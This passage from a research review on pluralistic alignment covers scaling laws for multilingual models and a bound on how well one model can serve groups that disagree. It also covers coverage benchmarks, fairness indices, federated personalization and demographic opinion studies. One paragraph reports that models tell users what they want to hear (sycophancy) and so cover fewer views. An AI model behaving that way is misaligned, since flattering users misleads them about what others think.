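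Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much size helps. They ran 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. They describe the loss on one language as

L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in that language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of size or data removes, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that more languages use up capacity. The negative one, −0.04, means that they also help each other, so each language needs less text of its own.

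To serve four times as many languages without losing quality, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. Training takes 1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.8 times the computation, only slightly less than training four models of the original size. But the developer ends up with one model instead of four, and languages with little text benefit from the others. If the law holds for larger increases, sixteen times as many languages would need only about twice the parameters.

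Averages again hide differences between participants. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much training on each of 38 languages helps or hurts each of the others. Whether language X helped language Y didn't predict whether Y helped X (the correlation was −0.11). Pairs that shared a script interfered less. Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with all the other languages considered. A small group can thus lose from sharing a model while a larger one gains, even when the groups don't disagree.

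### How small models lose rare preferences

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why rare tasks suffer. It studies a simplified model in which many tasks share N features and each task has its own output layer. The paper proves that the best model keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. A rare task's features therefore rank below equally important features of a common task.

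Suppose 90% of the data come from one group and 10% from another. Each group needs its own features, with importance 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The utilities are:

| Feature | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Third | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Fourth | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| Fifth | 0.056 | 0.006 |

A model with room for four features keeps four of the majority's and none of the minority's. With room for a fifth, it adds the minority's most important feature. More data with the same mix of groups wouldn't help the smaller model, because the ranking of features would stay the same.

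Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Small models improved briefly after each batch containing the task, then lost the improvement as training on other text continued. In a 20-million-parameter model, gradients from the other text often overlapped by chance with the direction needed to learn the rare task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost zero. Huang and colleagues add that showing a task more often may solve the problem with fewer resources than enlarging the model.

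Later stages of training provide some similar evidence. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025), mixing several tasks lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual mathematics test by 8%. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on a mix matched its best score from training on mathematics alone, with 11,000 mathematics examples instead of 18,000. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on several subjects with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Mixed training raised accuracy on 16 of 30 competition problems and lowered it on 11. Some of those changes may be chance, but every problem had one right answer, so any real losses came from interference.

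Commercial chatbots run on much larger models than most of these models, so lack of capacity probably explains little of the harm to minority groups. A developer can check by training a larger model on the same data. If a minority group's negative transfer gap shrinks toward zero, the harm was interference. If the gap persists but disappears when the prompt names the group, the harm was contradiction.

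### The limit for contradiction

For contradiction there is a limit that no model can beat. Let p₁ and p₂ be the distributions of answers that two groups want for the same prompt. Their total variation distance is

d(p₁, p₂) = ½ · Σ |p₁(y) − p₂(y)|,

summed over all answers y. It is 0 if the groups want the same distribution and 1 if they have no acceptable answer in common. Call a policy's distance from a group its miss. If d is the distance between the two groups, every policy that gives both the same distribution misses at least one of them by d/2 or more. The proof takes two steps:

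1. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For any policy π, d(p₁, π) + d(π, p₂) ≥ d(p₁, p₂).
2. If two numbers add up to at least d, the larger is at least d/2.

The midpoint of the two groups' distributions is exactly d/2 from each, so the bound can't be improved. The proof doesn't depend on parameters, data or training methods. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model must misrepresent some group, but the d/2 bound also covers policies trained with a separate reward model for each group.

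Suppose the first group wants A and B in proportions (0.8, 0.2), the second wants (0.2, 0.8), and 90% of people belong to the first. The distance between the two preferences is 0.6, so a model that gives both groups the same proportions must miss at least one group's preference by 0.30 or more.

| Policy | Share of replies giving A | Majority's miss | Minority's miss | Average miss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
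| Averaged preferences | 74% | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.108 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The majority's own distribution | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Always A | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| A separate distribution for each group | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged policy misses the minority by nine times as much as the majority. Switching to the maximin answer reduces the minority's miss by 0.24 and raises the majority's by the same amount. Between 20% and 80%, the two misses add up to 0.6, so any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. Ignoring the minority altogether gives the lowest average miss, lower than averaging preferences does. Because of preference collapse, ordinary RLHF with a small β would come close to the fourth row.

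With more than two groups, the limit can be higher. If three groups each want a different answer every time, at least one of those answers makes up at most a third of the replies, so the group that wants it gets a different answer at least two thirds of the time.

For a set of prompts, the bound uses the average distance. If two groups differ by 0.6 on one prompt in ten and agree on the rest, the worse-served group's average miss is at least 0.03. This small average could still matter, because the disputed prompts may be the ones people care about most.

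A miss of zero means the policy reproduces the group's split, but a member of the first group who wants B still gets A in 80% of replies.

### Telling the model who is asking

The bound assumes that both groups send the model the same input. If the prompt also names the user's group, the inputs differ, and a single model can achieve the result in the last row of the table. Predictors conditioned on a group or a person, described earlier, avoid the bound this way, but how well they work depends on the quality of the model's information about the user.

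The bound also covers imperfect information about the user. Suppose the model sees a signal, such as a few of the user's past choices, and let t be the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of signals. The distributions of answers the groups receive can differ by at most t, so the two misses add up to at least d − t, and the larger is at least (d − t)/2. If a signal identifies each group correctly 70% of the time, t is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and in the example the larger miss is still at least (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.10. If the signal carries no information, t is 0 and the bound is d/2, as before.

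A model may also be unable to give a group the answer it wants. *POW* (2025) used indirect tasks to map the political positions that language models would express. Most models appeared unable to articulate views associated with the authoritarian left or the liberal right. If a developer's earlier training has removed a position, naming the group that holds it may not restore it.

Telling a model the user's opinion can itself do harm. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real people's answers to open questions into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer when they were told the user's own belief, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A user who asked for their own group's view might welcome this, but someone who mentioned a belief in passing and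 wanted to know what others think would be worse off.

Conditioning also fails when people care about what the model tells others. If one group wants the model to refuse a certain request no matter who makes it, refusing only that group's members doesn't satisfy them.

### Answers that present several views

The other way to keep one model is to find an answer that both groups accept. Suppose a third answer, C, is Overton-pluralistic, meaning that it explains both positions, and most people in each group are happy with it. The majority now wants A, B and C in proportions (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), and the minority wants (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The distance between them falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the bound from 0.30 to 0.10. But if the minority rejects C and still wants (0.2, 0.8, 0), the distance rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

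Ordinary fine-tuning already moves models somewhat in this direction. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to give longer answers that combine several of the responses the original model would have given separately. The study covered two English question-answering datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. It can't show whether the original model left out some views.

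Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers grouped the participants by opinion and counted a group as covered if its rating passed a threshold of 4. A model's score is the fraction of groups it covers.

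The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, and DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored highest. On a question with five groups of opinion, a typical answer would therefore represent about two. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Because such studies are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking.

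Neutral answers don't solve the problem. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models that scored higher on political neutrality tended to score lower on the benchmark. A neutral answer may leave everybody feeling unrepresented.

Training can raise coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded a model for each reference view its answer matched and for keeping its views distinct. Each sentence could match only one reference view, so the model couldn't earn the reward twice for the same point. The table gives average coverage scores on their test.

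| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for several views | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |

Training helped much more than asking. But the larger model's score fell from 54.6 on questions with five reference views to 42.3 on those with ten, and was 45.1 on those with more than ten. A language model generated the reference views and humans only reviewed them, so any view the model never produced would be missing from both the reward and the test.

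*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* raises a similar concern about human data. A benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its participants hold. A model could get a perfect score on a benchmark with only American participants and still leave out views common in Nigeria or Japan.

Covering more views also doesn't always please more people. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that Poole-Dayan and colleagues' score rises with every view an answer adds. But including one group's view may lower another group's approval, and long answers are harder to read. Coverage scores don't detect the case above, in which the minority rejects C.

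Some tasks require a single decision. A model that moderates comments has to remove a post or leave it up, and an agent that books a restaurant has to choose one. When groups disagree about such decisions, describing both positions doesn't settle what the model should do.

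## How large are the minority gaps, and does personalization close them?

A single model can give two groups opposite answers if it knows who is asking. Whether developers should personalize it depends on how badly a shared model serves small groups and whether personalized versions serve them better. Researchers measure both in several ways, which can produce very different results for the same model.

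### Measuring a gap

Suppose ten groups each score a model between 0 and 1. The table compares five possible outcomes. Its last column is the fairness index used in *PluralLLM* and *APPA*, 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by their average.

| Scores | Average | Minimum | Standard deviation | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups at 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 1 |
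| Five at 0.98, five at 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Nine at 0.90, one at 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Nine at 0.90, one at 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Ten at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows have the same average. The standard deviation distinguishes the first row from the next two, but only the minimum shows that a single group is at 0.50. However, the minimum exaggerates gaps when groups have little test data. If 60 groups all had a true accuracy of 0.70 and a developer tested each on 50 questions, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 0.55 by chance alone.

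None of these measures shows whether a group gained from sharing a model. Sharing helped the group at 0.50 if it would have scored 0.40 with a local model, but seriously harmed it if it would have scored 0.80.

### Jain's index

The fairness index is older than language models. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1998), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, a report first issued in 1984, proposed it for computer systems whose users share a limited resource. For n users with shares x, it is

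J = (Σx)² / (n · Σx²).

If the shares have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then Σx = nμ and Σx² = n(μ² + σ²), so J = μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + c²), where c = σ/μ. This is the formula in the preference papers.

Jain (1994), in *Fairness*, recommends dividing each user's share by the share that user should get, then calculating the index from these ratios. Those papers leave out the division. In his example, three connections should get 100, 40 and 15 megabits per second but actually get 50, 30 and 75. The division lowers the index from 0.89 to 0.50. For preferences, a natural divisor is the score that a group would get from its own best model, so that the ratio shows how far each group falls short of what is possible.

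Jain counts it as an advantage that the index equals 0.8 when 80% of users share equally and the rest get nothing. When the users are groups of people, this makes a high value less reassuring, because some groups may still score zero. Srewa and colleagues stop favouring badly served groups once the index reaches 0.9, which can happen when one group in ten scores zero and the rest score equally. *APPA* sets the threshold at 0.99, but nine groups at 0.90 and one at 0.61 would reach it. Each group affects the index less as the number of groups grows. With 60 groups, the index would be 0.98 if one scored zero and the others scored equally.

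The index also changes if a developer measures errors instead of scores. In the third row of the table, nine groups have an error of 0.10 and one has an error of 0.50. The index is 0.58 when calculated from these errors and 0.98 when calculated from the scores.

Finally, the index doesn't measure how good the scores are. In one ranking test by Srewa and colleagues, the index was about 0.99 even though the worst-served country scored only 0.28. The average score was only slightly higher, so the model served all the countries about equally badly.

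### Who was worse off on Reddit

Researchers have to train a local model for every participant to find out who does worse with a shared model. Yu and colleagues did this for 80,000 Reddit users, each with between 150 and 500 posts, and used the most recent tenth of each user's posts for testing.

Yu and colleagues also trained the shared model with two common protections. In differential privacy, the server shrinks every update that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise, to limit how much the model can reveal about any one participant. Median aggregation protects against sabotage by replacing the average of the updates with their median, parameter by parameter. The table shows how many users had a local model that was more accurate than the shared one, before and after each user adapted the shared model to their own posts.

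| Shared model | Worse off than alone | Still worse off after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 7,377 (9.22%) | 28 (0.04%) |
| Differential privacy | 16,931 (21.16%) | 1,465 (1.85%) |
| Median aggregation | 41,720 (52.15%) | 14,809 (18.72%) |

Both protections limit the influence of outliers, including users with unusual habits. Suppose 90 clients' updates leave a parameter unchanged and 10 raise it by 1. The average rises by 0.1, but the median doesn't change, and wouldn't even if 49 of the 100 updates raised the parameter. Shrinking updates has a milder effect. With the maximum length of 15 that Yu and colleagues used, an update of length 60 shrinks by three quarters, and one of length 10 is unchanged.

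The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 clients. One client was worse off under ordinary averaging, 11 under differential privacy and 34 under median aggregation.

Under ordinary averaging, the shared model was about as accurate for the users who lost accuracy by sharing as it was for users overall, predicting 20.3% of their words correctly, compared with 20.0% for all users. When Yu and colleagues retrained the shared model without these users, its accuracy on their posts fell by only 0.2 points, so including their data had barely improved its predictions for them.

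### What local adaptation recovered

Yu and colleagues tried four ways for a user to adapt the finished model without anyone else's help:

- retrain the whole model on the user's posts;
- retrain only its top layer;
- retrain it with a penalty for changing parameters that matter to other users;
- retrain it while keeping its predictions close to those of the shared model.

They applied these techniques to the 79,097 users with enough varied text. The counts in the table's last column appear to use each user's best result, so any single technique would probably have left more people worse off.

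Adaptation raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for the ordinary model and by 2.1 points for each of the models protected by differential privacy or median aggregation. Differential privacy had lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and median aggregation by 2.8, so on average adaptation more than made up for the first loss and recovered most of the second. On the photographs, no client did worse after adaptation than it would have by training alone.

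Nearly one user in five still did better alone after median aggregation. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median kept these users from contributing to the shared model at all, so adaptation began from a poor starting point. If they are right, a group may need some influence over the shared model even if it will later get its own version.

### When personalization harms a group

Personalization can also make a model worse for the group it is meant to help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, studied medical models that use characteristics such as sex and age. They compare each with a generic model, trained without those characteristics, and propose two tests. Let R_g(h) be the error of model h on group g, h₀ the generic model, and h_g the personalized model when it is told that a patient belongs to g. For every group g and every other group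 g′, the tests require:

1. R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀): no group does worse than with the generic model.
2. R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′): no group would do better with another group's version.

If a model fails the first test, some people would get better predictions by withholding their group, and if it fails the second, by lying about it.

One of their models screens for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. Adding sex and age gave these errors on the training data:

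| Group | People | Generic | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The overall error fell by a point, but the error rose for men under 30 and women over 60. These groups are so small that the increases amount to about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women, which is weak evidence of harm on its own. The results on new patients are more worrying, because personalization raised the overall error by 1.0 point and the error of the worst-affected group by 9.6 points.

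Suriyakumar and colleagues found similar problems in clinical data. Adding group characteristics in the standard way harmed at least one group by a statistically significant margin on four of six datasets.

### Why a group's own label can mislead

The standard method gives each characteristic its own correction. A model might raise the risk score by one amount for young patients and by another for women, then add both for young women. Suriyakumar and colleagues show how this fails with an invented population:

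| Group | Truth | Generic model's errors | Personalized model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 healthy | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 healthy | 0 | 0 |

With separate corrections for age and sex, the score for young women always equals the score for young men, plus the score for older women, minus the score for older men. If the model correctly scores young men and older women above zero and older men below zero, it must also score young women above zero. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are now on young women.

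A reward model that adds up separate adjustments for age, religion and country could mispredict what young religious people prefer in the same way. More flexible models avoid this mistake but need more data from each combination of characteristics.

On the apnea data, training a separate model for each group lowered the error on new patients by 7.0 points overall but raised one group's error by 7.8 points. On another dataset, it raised the error of HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10%. No technique worked best in every case, and Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking every group.

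They also propose a simple remedy of giving each group the model that works best for it. They tried this on 2,066 patients with kidney injury, choosing among a generic model, a personalized one and separate models for each combination of sex and race. The personalized model had lowered the overall error but raised it for two groups of men. Assigning those groups the generic model removed that increase, and for Black women a separate model cut the error by 33 points. A developer has to choose the models on one set of data and check them on another, because the best of three noisy results will look better than it is.

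It is hard to check whether personalization helps a small group. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive how many people from a group are needed to guarantee that a gain on the training data carries over to new people. For a fairly simple model (a complexity of 10 in their formula) and a gain of five points, the number is roughly 170,000. This is a worst-case bound and real needs are much smaller, but the number still grows with the inverse square of the expected gain, so halving the gain quadruples it.

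### Whose opinions language models match

Evidence about language models usually comes from opinion surveys. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models with 60 US groups, producing a dataset called OpinionQA. GlobalOpinionQA extends the idea to countries, with 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, according to *SimBench* (2025). One question asks whether men make better business executives than women do.

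The OpinionQA score measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match a group's. On a question with four ordered options, moving every answer by one step changes the score by a third of a point. The gap of 0.028 between "very liberal" respondents and conservatives in the 2023 study is therefore less than a tenth of a step per answer, which is small compared with the model's distance of almost a full step from either group.

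Newer small models can have wider gaps, at least when scored against predicted opinions. Before preference training, the models in *APPA* averaged 0.68 to 0.76 across US groups but scored 0.56 to 0.66 for the worst-served group. Switching reward models may not help the lowest-ranked groups, because *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that groups ranked similarly under every reward model tested, although their scores varied between models.

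The countries that models match best are mostly Western. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites an evaluation of seven models in 64 countries by Liu, Kaneko and Chu. The models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. But a model doesn't necessarily match the country where it was built best. When Czolgowski and Iyasele tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model, the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worse than any other model matched any country.

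Results also depend on what researchers ask. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers with the results of Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 agreed with the outcome of 97.9% of the votes and Grok with 60.4%. Grok answered yes to only 3 of 48 proposals, which the paper attributes to an aversion to change rather than to ideology. High agreement with the outcomes doesn't show pluralism, because a model that always sides with the winners never gives the losing side's answer.

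### Knowing a group's views and expressing them

The largest current models can often predict how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predict groups' answers to recent opinion surveys. In 382 cases, a group differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise. The models got the direction right in 79.3% to 82.9% of these cases, counting a prediction equal to the national figure as half right. They made such predictions in 14% to 20% of the cases, and in the rest they got the direction right 87% to 88% of the time.

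Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models could often state a group's distribution of opinions accurately but failed to reproduce it when they answered as individual members. A developer who personalizes by naming the group in the prompt relies on the model to answer as a member would.

Naming the group usually helps, but not always. Tao and colleagues, also cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that specifying a country in the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in later GPT models. For the remaining 19% to 29%, the personalized answers were no closer than the generic ones. Some of those countries may therefore fail the first test of Suriyakumar and colleagues, and the average improvement would not show it.

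Fine-tuning a model on the groups it serves worst can leave other groups as the worst served. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided survey respondents from the three countries into 63 groups by sex, age and education, and trained a small adapter on the five groups that each model matched worst. For Bielik-11B, the Polish model, training on fewer than 1,200 examples reduced the mismatch by 16.8% and improved the match for all five groups. The worst-served groups were elderly Americans before training and elderly Chinese afterwards, with no group on both lists. Because all groups shared one adapter, this is evidence about retraining a single model for its worst-served groups. Separate adapters would have left the model unchanged for the other groups.

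### Whose ratings, and what happens to disagreement

Survey answers are only a proxy for what people want from a chatbot. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to questions about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

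People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases. This figure overstates the conflict, because any difference on the five-point scale counts as disagreement, and two people choosing at random would differ 80% of the time. Agreement within each demographic group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A version of the model for all conservatives or all women would therefore average over a lot of disagreement among its users.

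Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between training on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. These differences probably arise because ratings from a group that already finds the responses acceptable change the model less.

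How Ali and colleagues processed the ratings mattered more. The next table shows by how many points training reduced toxicity when they combined conflicting ratings in different ways.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater per response | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which all raters agree | 3.9 |

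Keeping every rating worked 53% better than a majority vote. Majority voting discards outlying judgments, much as median aggregation did with the outlying Reddit users. The amount of data probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did nearly as well as keeping them all. The number of options on the rating scale mattered less, although cutting it to two shrank the drop in toxicity from 24.2 points to 19.8. The training method mattered too. When Ali and colleagues trained for both qualities at once, Direct Preference Optimization reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and group relative policy optimization by 2.0.

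GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models, so the results show that a group's ratings change a model's behaviour, but not that the group's members prefer the change. A model trained on conservatives' ratings may suit conservatives better even if GPT-4o-mini scores it lower on emotional awareness.

### When the answers are too alike

A preference dataset can record a disagreement only if the candidate replies differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, people's choices can't reveal this disagreement.

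Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. Most sets of replies contrasted either traditional with secular values, or an emphasis on economic and physical security with an emphasis on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models they tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive replies in English, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

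That figure depends on counting a person as matched if they scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The main analysis also left out cases where people chose the default Llama reply, so it may understate how many people are content with existing model replies.

Sampling more replies from the same model doesn't solve the problem. Between 60% and 80% of sets of four sampled replies contained no traditional reply, or none that emphasized security. Zhang and colleagues instead asked each model to write four replies at once, representing diverse values. Averaged across models, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one emphasizing security rose from 30% to 53%.

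### PRISM and Community Alignment

The difference in sampling affects what models can learn from training. PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people compared replies from 21 models, often in conversations about values. Zhang and colleagues used its prompts to train Llama models toward each of the four values. With PRISM's original replies, none of four standard methods steered the models effectively, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. With the more varied replies, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a method can learn from the data but doesn't measure how satisfied people would be.

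Zhang and colleagues then used varied replies to build a new dataset, Community Alignment. The table compares it with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for measuring contradiction because ten people judge each prompt, so researchers can compare answers to the same question. When only one person judges each prompt, a difference between two groups could come from their preferences or from the questions they asked. Each person in the last row also makes more comparisons, so researchers can keep some for testing after a method has learned from the rest.

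### Which gaps have closed

Personalization has worked most clearly for predicting recorded data. After ordinary federated averaging, local adaptation left almost no Reddit user with a less accurate model than one trained only on their own data. FedFew also raised accuracy for the worst-served client on two medical datasets, although it used a few shared models rather than one per client.

For preferences, the evidence comes mostly from simulated people, as with SharedRep-RLHF, or from survey answers, as with Group Preference Optimization.

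These experiments do not show whether real members of small groups prefer the replies of a model personalized for them. A study could test this by adapting the two tests of Suriyakumar and colleagues. Members of each group would compare replies from their own version of the model with replies from the generic model and from the other groups' versions, without knowing which was which.

Such a study would be large. Each comparison needs about 780 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that 55% of a group prefers one version to another. Six groups require 6 comparisons with the generic model and 30 with other groups' versions, or about 28,000 judgments. Sixty groups require 3,600 comparisons and 2.8 million judgments, twelve times as many as Community Alignment contains. Comparing each of the sixty groups' versions only with the generic model would take about 47,000 judgments. That would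 show which groups personalization harms, but not which would be better off with another group's version.

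## Which groups count, and which disagreements should be settled in common?

Every method described so far starts from a list of groups or builds one from people's choices, and a developer can measure harm only to the groups on that list. The four views therefore also differ on two questions of values: who should count as a group, and when groups that disagree should get different answers rather than a common one.

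### How much demographic labels explain

Developers usually define groups by labels such as age, sex and race. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in people's judgments such labels explain. They used ten datasets in which several people judged the same texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. The labels explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation, and the highest figure came from a dataset that also recorded people's attitudes and habits. By comparison, personal variables explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, although these too included attitudes.

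*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for judgments of offensiveness. No single demographic label explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Two people with the same label agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people with different ones.

Groups can still conflict when the figures are this low. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer answer A to answer B. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variation, and two people from the same group agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for people from different groups. Yet the two majorities want opposite answers. Giving each group its majority's answer would satisfy 60% of people, while any single policy would satisfy 50%. In the earlier example, where 80% of one group and 20% of the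 other prefer A, membership would explain 36% of the variation, far more than any label did in these annotation studies.

Demographic labels help more in predicting a group's average judgment than an individual's, because personal quirks cancel out in an average. When Wang and colleagues added annotators' demographic profiles to a prompt, language models predicted individual judgments hardly any better (balanced accuracy rose from 58.7% to 58.9%), but the squared error of their estimates for whole groups fell from 0.263 to 0.230. Demographic labels are therefore more useful for checking whether a model neglects a group than for guessing what one member wants.

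In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators' demographic groups help a model predict who will find a comment toxic. The model had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators. Adding a layer for each demographic group didn't significantly improve its predictions, and layers for randomly assigned groups worked just as well. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that each member of a group resembles the group's average.

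Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found that demographic labels barely improved predictions even for people whose past choices were unknown. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people. For people in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. The labels helped mainly with people whose combination of labels was unique and therefore worked like an ID. This favours methods that learn from a person's own choices, such as Group Preference Optimization.

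Some disagreement has little to do with groups. Pan, Yu and colleagues report in *FGD-Align* that annotators disagreed on 39% of the examples in one preference dataset and 24% in another, often about length, format, vague requests or refusals.

### Intersections, and minorities within minorities

Grouping people by one label can also hide differences that appear only when it is combined with another. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. But the researchers estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either sex to call one safe. An average for all women would hide both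 patterns. These estimates rest on small groups, since only 24 raters were East Asian and 10 were Indigenous.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports little sign of such combined effects among 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The study compared each person's answers about values with those of ten commercial language models. A statistical method that allowed labels to interact predicted people's agreement with the models hardly better than one that added up their separate effects. Both findings can be true because the study averaged over dozens of questions, and a combination of labels that matters on one topic may make no difference on average.

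Dividing people into finer groups soon leaves too little data for each group. Four attributes with five values each give 625 combinations, so a dataset with as many annotators as Community Alignment would have fewer than six people per combination on average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group toward those of related groups, much as Ditto's penalty pulls a client's model toward the global model. The paper also recommends testing models on questions where groups agree, because a model that gives different groups different answers to those questions is reproducing stereotypes.

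Groups that look uniform from outside may be divided on the issues that matter most to them. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared subgroups within Singapore. The subgroups were unanimous on 10 of the 20 questions about security but on none of the 12 about religious values.

A model trained for a group can harm the minority inside it. Suppose 70% of a religious community want recipes that follow its dietary rules and 30% don't. A shared model that ignores the rules suits the 30%. With a small β, preference collapse within the group would make the community's own model follow the rules in nearly every reply, so 70% of members would gain and 30% would lose. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that studies of cultural alignment usually compare group averages, so a model could score well by giving every member the same typical answer.

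### One client for a whole country

In the federated experiments of Srewa and colleagues, each client is a country. Wightman and colleagues provide some evidence on how much grouping people by country leaves out. A person's country explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely people matched a given language model. Fifteen other characteristics, including religion, income and education, together explained about as much. Country and these characteristics combined still left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. When the questions concerned only basic values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or security, country explained much less for most models.

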